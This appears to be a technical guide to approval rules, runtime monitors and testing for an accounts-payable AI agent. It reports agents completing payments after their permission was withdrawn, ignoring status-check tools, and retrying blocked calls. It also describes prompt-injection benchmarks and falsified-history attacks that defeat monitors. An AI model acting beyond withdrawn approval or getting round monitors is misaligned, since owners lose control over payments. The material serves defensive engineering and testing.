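*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about approvals in the coding agents Cursor and Claude Code and the agent OpenClaw. The flaws have all since been fixed. In 12 of the advisories, the approval had never covered what the product did. For example, one user saw a command without its hidden arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script.

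The proposed remedy is for the service that carries out the action to check its full justification in the same indivisible step. The parts of the justification must also match each other. Suppose staff approve an invoice for $1,500, and the supplier then corrects it to $1,900. Staff approve the new version but withdraw that approval an hour later, while the old approval remains valid. If the service checked separately that a valid approval exists and that the invoice is up to date, both checks would pass, although no valid approval covers $1,900.

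If approvals and payments are in different services, one database transaction can't cover both. The approval service can instead issue a single-use pass with an expiry time, which the payment service marks as used when it pays. If an approval is withdrawn, a pass already issued can still work until it expires, or longer if the payment service's clock is behind the approval service's. If passes are valid for 60 seconds, the owners should wait at least that long after the exit before they consider payments stopped.

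Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents stop by themselves when their permission changes in the middle of a task. Their instructions stated that they could act only while the approval and its conditions still held. The table shows how often they completed the task with an unauthorized action:

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Tool for checking the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
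| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable has fewer runs because its provider's safeguards refused the others. The first column partly reflects changes that the agents couldn't see. But the last column shows that most models didn't check even when they could, whereas a notice worked almost perfectly with the three strongest models. The program that enforces R4 should therefore also tell the agent that the wind-down has begun. Enforcement is still needed, because most of Qwen's remaining failures came from sending the final request before a notice could arrive.

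### Undoing what the agent has already done

Some work can't be finished after an exit, so the agent or a person has to reverse it. Databases have a method for this, the saga, which *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies to agents. A saga divides a long transaction into small steps and gives each step a compensating action. For a supplier payment, these might be:

| Step | Compensating action | What remains |
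|---|---|---|
| Reserve $2,000 of the budget | Release the reservation | Nothing |
| Write the ledger entry | Add a reversing entry | Both entries, for auditors to see |
| Pay the supplier | Ask for a refund | The money is gone until the supplier agrees |
| Email the supplier about the payment | Send a correction | The supplier may have read the first email and acted on it |

The owners should define these actions in advance. *RAC* criticizes an earlier system, SagaLLM, for using a language model to find the compensating action and its inputs, because the model may invent them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions by whether the system can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorization for those it can't.

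Many actions may fall into that last group. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) rated 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change something, they placed 115 in their least reversible class. The exact share is uncertain because these are draft ratings made with the help of AI, and when one of the two reviewed a sample of 148, he agreed with only 75. He rated 67 of the other 73 as harder to undo.

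Restoring even a perfect backup can erase changes made since it was taken. Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit a file, let a second writer change another paragraph, and then restored the original, which erased both changes. A merge that reversed only the program's edit kept the second writer's work when the two had changed different paragraphs, but it left overlapping changes unresolved. The clerk may likewise have corrected a ledger entry after the exit, so the agent's reversal should check for changes before it overwrites anything.

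Compensation also needs permission, so it belongs among R4's wind-down actions. It sometimes needs money too, and any bank fee for recalling a payment has to come out of the $500. A refund wouldn't restore the budget, because R1 counts what the agent pays out. An email can't be taken back once the supplier has read it, so the agent should send it last, after the bank has confirmed the payment.

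## Testing history-based rules before relying on them

The owners of the accounts-payable agent now have four rules, a ledger and a stopping procedure. Before they connect these to a real bank account, they need to know whether the rules stop the right payments and how much ordinary work they also stop. They can start with recorded runs, which a monitor can check without anyone running an agent.

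### Five rules on recorded runs

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) replayed three public collections of runs through MonPoly, the temporal-logic monitor. In AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, agents do office, banking and travel tasks. STAC contains 483 attacks, each made of calls that look harmless individually. R-Judge contains 571 records of agents' behavior, labeled safe or unsafe.

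All five rules forbid the agent from taking a risky action without an earlier approval. The risky actions are deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out and changing settings or devices.

| Collection | Attacks or unsafe runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | It contains none |
| AgentDojo, all tasks | 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
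| AgentDojo, banking only | 97.4% | 19 of 24 (79.2%) |
| AgentDojo, travel only | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

The last column shows the benign firing rate, the share of harmless runs in which at least one rule fires. The rate of 29.3% is far too high for the rules to be used to block calls. Kekatos and colleagues suggest using them to select runs for human review instead, but that would still be a lot of work if attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 were a successful attack, only about one in 420 flagged runs would be a successful attack.

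The AgentDojo figures come from runs of GPT-4o, an old model. Across the 22 models with recorded runs, the rules flagged 48% to 92% of successful attacks and 17% to 35% of harmless runs.

Two other monitors, VeriMon and DejaVu, flagged the same number of STAC attacks, so the monitor isn't causing the problem. The cause is that the recordings lack the history the rules refer to. In AgentDojo, the user gives one instruction at the start and nothing after it, and none of the 68 tools grants an approval. The condition "without an earlier approval" is therefore always true, and the rule about money flags every transfer. A list of risky tool names would have given the same results. In banking, where ordinary tasks also move money, the five rules together flag about four in five harmless runs.

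STAC's users speak several times, but a user gives permission before the harmful step in only 3 of the 483 attacks. None of the three collections records the time of each call, so rules like R2 or the one-hour limit in R3 can't be tested on them.

### Rules tied to specific data

Two banking runs in AgentDojo can contain the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions, send money. In one run, the money goes to a supplier who appears in the past transactions. In the other, it goes to an account number that appears only in an email from an attacker. Kekatos and colleagues wrote a rule that flags a transfer only if the payee is missing from the earlier account data, and a similar one for the recipients of emails:

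| Rule (runs of GPT-4o) | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any transfer | 79.2% | 11 of 25 |
| Transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 6 of 25 |
| Any message or file sent out | 42.5% | 7 of 46 |
| Email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 5 of 46 |

The banking figures are lower than in the first table because each row here covers a single rule, while the first table counts a run if any of the five rules fires.

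The payee rule is a real improvement, though a smaller one for most models than for GPT-4o. The rule's benign firing rate fell by 20 percentage points on GPT-4o's runs, but the median drop across the 22 models was 8. The paper also reports very strong statistical significance for the reduction, which means little because narrowing a rule can only reduce the number of runs it flags. The reduction has to be weighed against the number of attacks the narrower rule no longer catches.

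A rule like this depends on the history being genuine. If an attacker can write into the history, the monitor will accept the attacker's account as a known payee. In tests, planted entries defeated the check in 94% of the flagged banking runs and 99% of the flagged email runs. Kekatos and colleagues then changed the rule to accept a value only if it came from a lookup the agent had actually made. Planted entries no longer had any effect, and the rule flagged as many attacks and harmless runs as before. An attacker who controls the tool that answers the lookup could still get past the rule.

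The weak rule and the repaired rule gave identical results on untampered runs, so the owners can't tell whether a rule is sound just by replaying their own past payments. They also have to test it on some deliberately falsified histories.

### What a trace has to record

Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for each event. Grouped by purpose, they are:

| Purpose | Fields | Use for the accounts-payable agent |
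|---|---|---|
| When, and in which history | Timestamp, session | The time windows in R1, R2 and R3 |
| Who did what | Actor, tool, action | Telling payments from lookups |
| To what or whom | Object, recipient | Matching an approval to an invoice |
| On whose authority | Approval number | "Unused" in R3 |
| Where a value came from | Source, trust domain | Telling the supplier register from an email |
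| What changed | State before, state after | Showing that an invoice went from unpaid to paid |

The list has no field for the amount, which R1 needs, or for whether an event is a request, a response or an error. The owners should add both fields and the key that identifies retries.

An approval field also stays empty if nobody has a chance to approve anything. For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues looked at τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose policy tells agents to ask before changing an order or booking. In 52.5% of the 1,980 recorded runs, the user gave permission before the change.

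The way rules identify tools by name also needs checking. The first version of the study treated any tool whose name contained "ack" (for "acknowledge") as an approval. This included "invite_user_to_slack", so inviting a colleague to a chat counted as permission for everything afterwards. Another pattern treated looking up transactions as moving money. Correcting both kinds of error raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1%. The owners should list every tool by hand instead of matching parts of names, and have somebody else check the list.

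### From the written policy to the formal rule

Many companies already have their rules in prose. AWS's authoring tool, extended to Dogwood in August 2026, uses a language model to translate them. As AWS describes it, the tool works in four steps:

1. It splits the document into single rules.
2. It sets aside those that Dogwood can't express.
3. It translates the rest, using the names and fields of the agent's tools.
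4. It runs each policy through Dogwood's compiler and, if there are errors, tries again a limited number of times.

The second step matters for R4 because a policy engine can't carry out the handover to a person, so the tool should set that part aside. An owner who looked only at the finished policies might not notice that the handover was missing.

The compiler detects a tool name that doesn't exist, but it can't detect that a rule has the wrong meaning. If the translation of R3 lost the word "unused", the policy would still compile, and the agent could pay the same invoice repeatedly for an hour. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that the gap in meaning between prose and formal rules "remains unclosed".

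To make prose rules clearer, AWS recommends stating whether a rule concerns attempts or completed actions, how far back it looks, what it counts by, and whether a value exactly at the limit is allowed. R2, for example, could mean three payments by the agent or three to each supplier. A translator has to pick one, and because both versions compile, compiling the rule won't reveal a wrong choice.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) gives the model less freedom. The model only fills in one of a few fixed forms, and ordinary code turns the form into a formula and rejects unknown tools. This prevents malformed rules, but a rule can still leave out part of what the user meant. In one example, the user wants the agent to update a password only if it finds a suspicious transaction. The formula requires that the update remain possible after the agent has checked the transactions. This guards against an attacker who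 tells the agent to stop early, but an agent that always changed the password would also satisfy the formula.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the paper behind FORGE, suggests checking that every requirement in the prose has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the prose. AWS's tool returns each policy with the sentence it came from, and AWS's *PolicyGenerationAsset* recommends using this to verify that nothing is missing. A reviewer still has to check each condition within the sentence, because a policy for R3 that omitted the "unused" condition would still appear next to the right sentence.

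Reading formal rules takes expertise, as *interwhen* (2026) points out, and even experts make mistakes. For *LEANGUARD* (2026), Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues had a language model draft 45 rules from customer-service policies and then corrected them by hand. Two of the final rules are stricter than the policies. In tests, the guard stopped 1,702 calls, 164 of them only because of those two rules.

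### Small traces with known answers

The most useful check needs no knowledge of Dogwood. Before anyone translates a rule, the person responsible for it writes down a few short sequences of events and the answer each should get. AWS's documentation does this for most of its example policies. Each rule needs at least one trace that complies and one that breaks it, with as little difference between them as possible. R3 makes four demands, so it needs four violations:

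| Trace | Answer to the last payment | Demand it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Approve 1041 at 09:00, pay 1041 at 09:30 | Allow | All four |
| Pay 1041 at 09:30 | Deny | There was an approval |
| Approve 1042 at 09:00, pay 1041 at 09:30 | Deny | Same invoice |
| Approve 1041 at 08:00, pay 1041 at 09:01 | Deny | Within the last hour |
| Approve 1041 at 09:00, pay it at 09:30 and again at 09:40 | Deny | Unused |

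The owners can check the tests by removing one requirement from the rule at a time. If they remove the invoice number requirement and the test in the third row still passes, something else is blocking that payment, so the row doesn't test that requirement.

They can also change a trace in ways that have a predictable effect. Moving an approval past the one-hour limit must change the answer, while adding an unrelated event must not. Adding an unrelated event would have exposed the faulty version of R3 that accepted a 65-minute-old approval because it measured the approval's age at the previous event. If an unrelated lookup is added one minute before the payment, that version denies the same payment.

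Kekatos and colleagues ran 780 such tests, along with 1,400 artificial traces that included cases on each side of a time limit, and MonPoly answered all of them correctly. They wrote the traces for the rules MonPoly was checking, so the result shows that the software follows its formulas, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the rules would catch.

### Limits, faults and bad timing

The next tests run the whole system, including the gateway, the ledger and a simulated bank. A script should send the calls, because a model may not produce the same ones twice. It's best to test each rule alone first. Otherwise R4 would stop a new invoice that takes the total past $4,500, and the test would never reach R1's limit.

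| Test | Steps | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $5,000 | Pay $2,000, $2,000 and $1,000. Repeat with $1,001 as the last amount | Allow $1,000, deny $1,001 |
| Exactly five minutes | Pay at 10:00:00, 10:01:00, 10:02:00 and 10:05:00. Repeat with 10:05:01 as the last time | Deny the first, allow the second, if a payment exactly five minutes old still counts |
| Parallel calls | Send three payments of $2,000 at once, many times over | Two go through each time |
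| Retry | Cut the connection after sending a $2,000 payment, then resend it with the same key | One payment at the bank, $2,000 in the ledger |
| Restart | Pay $4,000, restart every component, request $2,000 | Deny |
| Clock difference | Make three payments, then a fourth a minute later through a server whose clock is six minutes fast | Deny |
| New session | Pay $4,000, start a new conversation, request $2,000 | Deny |
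| Policy change | Pay $4,000, edit any temporal policy, request $2,000 | Deny |
| Quick payment | Pay immediately after the approval arrives | Allow |
| Silence | Stop the approval service for two minutes while the agent does nothing | The clerk gets the handover message |

The five-minute test requires the tester to choose the timestamps, so it works better on a monitor such as MonPoly than on a live gateway. For parallel calls, adding a short delay between the check and the update makes a missing lock much easier to catch. AWS publishes the exact timestamp the evaluator used to order each request, which helps testers find clock differences.

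If R1 exists only as a Dogwood policy, it will fail the policy-change test, because editing the policy resets its history. A ledger should pass. The quick payment may also fail, because according to AWS the engine records a tool's response shortly after the call finishes, so the approval may not be recorded yet when the payment follows. The agent's software can avoid this by waiting briefly, and the test shows whether it waits long enough.

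Approvals also need tests in which something changes between the approval and the payment. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) uses pairs of scenarios, one where the change makes the action wrong and one where it doesn't. For example, an invoice's amount could change in the first scenario, and an internal comment on the invoice could change in the second. A guard that blocks both payments is safe, but it will annoy staff by blocking a valid payment.

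### Trials that only write to the log

Replaying past payments can now show how the new rules would have treated ordinary work. It makes sense to replay them under the old rules first and compare the results with the recorded decisions. Sankar and colleagues did this for their guard and reproduced all 7,720 decisions. If some results differ, either the log lacks something that the decisions depended on or the replay has a bug. A month of payments takes only moments to replay, since Kekatos and colleagues measured at least 52,000 events per second with MonPoly.

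After that, the new rules can run on live traffic without blocking anything. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes how to put a single policy into log-only mode while the others stay in force, or switch off enforcement for the whole policy engine. AgentCore counts the requests on which a log-only policy would have changed the decision. AWS treats a count that stays at zero as the main sign that enforcing the policy won't block current traffic.

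A zero can still be misleading, because a rule with a mistyped tool name never matches anything and also scores zero. This is why the small traces have to come first. AgentCore sometimes evaluates log-only policies incompletely, and it reports these cases in a separate count, which should also stay near zero.

R3 is hard to test because it is a permit. While the old permit for payments up to $2,500 is active, adding another permit can't turn an allowed payment into a denied one, so the trial counts no denials. Denials start only when the owners delete the old permit. They can avoid this problem by writing R3 as a forbid with an exception for payments that have a valid approval, as AWS does in an example about refunds above $500. The trial then counts every payment that R3 would have stopped.

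A log-only trial of R1 may overcount the payments that the rule would block. The trial marks the third payment of $2,000 but lets it through, which brings the total to $6,000, so it also marks a $900 payment ten minutes later. Under enforcement, R1 would have blocked the third payment, kept the total at $4,000, and allowed the $900. The first mark in any 24 hours is reliable, but somebody has to recalculate the later ones.

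AWS suggests collecting days or weeks of traffic when choosing thresholds. For this agent, the trial should include the end of a month, when many invoices fall due. Even if 300 harmless runs produce no false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 1%. Starting a trial may interrupt work, since adding a temporal policy ends open sessions and AWS mentions no exception for log-only policies.

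### What an agent does after a denial

Replays and log-only trials don't block any calls, so they can't show how an agent reacts when a rule blocks one. We can only guess what the agent would have done after the first denial. In 52% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, one of the five rules fired before the harmful call, typically one call before. Kekatos and colleagues leave open whether blocking that earlier call would have ended the attack or the agent would have found another way.

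Live tests give some idea. Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on customer-service tasks. When the guard said only that it had not carried out a call, the agents often sent the same call again. They did better when the guard named the broken rule and gave a hint:

| | Bare denial | Denial with reason and hint |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
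| Different actions denied | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions that later went through properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed (72.7% without a guard) | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The difference in completed tasks could be chance. Most denied actions never went through, but the low recovery rates aren't a failure in themselves, because many of those actions never should have. Larger models may react differently. FORGE's rules raised the success rate of three stronger models on airline tasks from 74.7% to 81.5%, but on AgentDojo they lowered the completion of harmless tasks from 83.7% to 62.5%. The effect of blocking depends on the rules and the work, so the owners can't infer it from somebody else's benchmark.

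They should therefore run the actual agent against a simulated bank and make it hit each limit. After R1 refuses the payment at 15:00, the agent might report the problem, turn to a smaller invoice, ask a sub-agent to pay, or try again every minute. Reporting the problem or turning to a smaller invoice is fine. Asking a sub-agent to pay tests whether the limit covers sub-agents, and retrying every minute can keep the agent locked out if the engine counts denied requests. They should also test the wording of the denial, because it can affect what the agent does next.

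### A checklist

| The envelope is ready if | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Every sentence of the written policy has a rule or another control | A list that pairs each sentence with its control, including the sentences that the authoring tool set aside |
| Each rule means what its owner intended | The owner's example traces all pass, and each violation gets through once its condition is gone |
| The log contains what the rules need | A replay that reproduces every past decision |
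| Outsiders can't plant false history | Test runs with falsified entries |
| The limits hold at the boundary and after faults | Results of the ten system tests, repeated after every policy or software change |
| Ordinary work gets through | Log-only results that include a month-end, with the number of harmless runs and how many the rules would have stopped |
| The agent copes with a denial | Live runs against a simulated bank |
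| A person can take over | A drill in which the clerk got the message and the list of invoices matched the bank's records |
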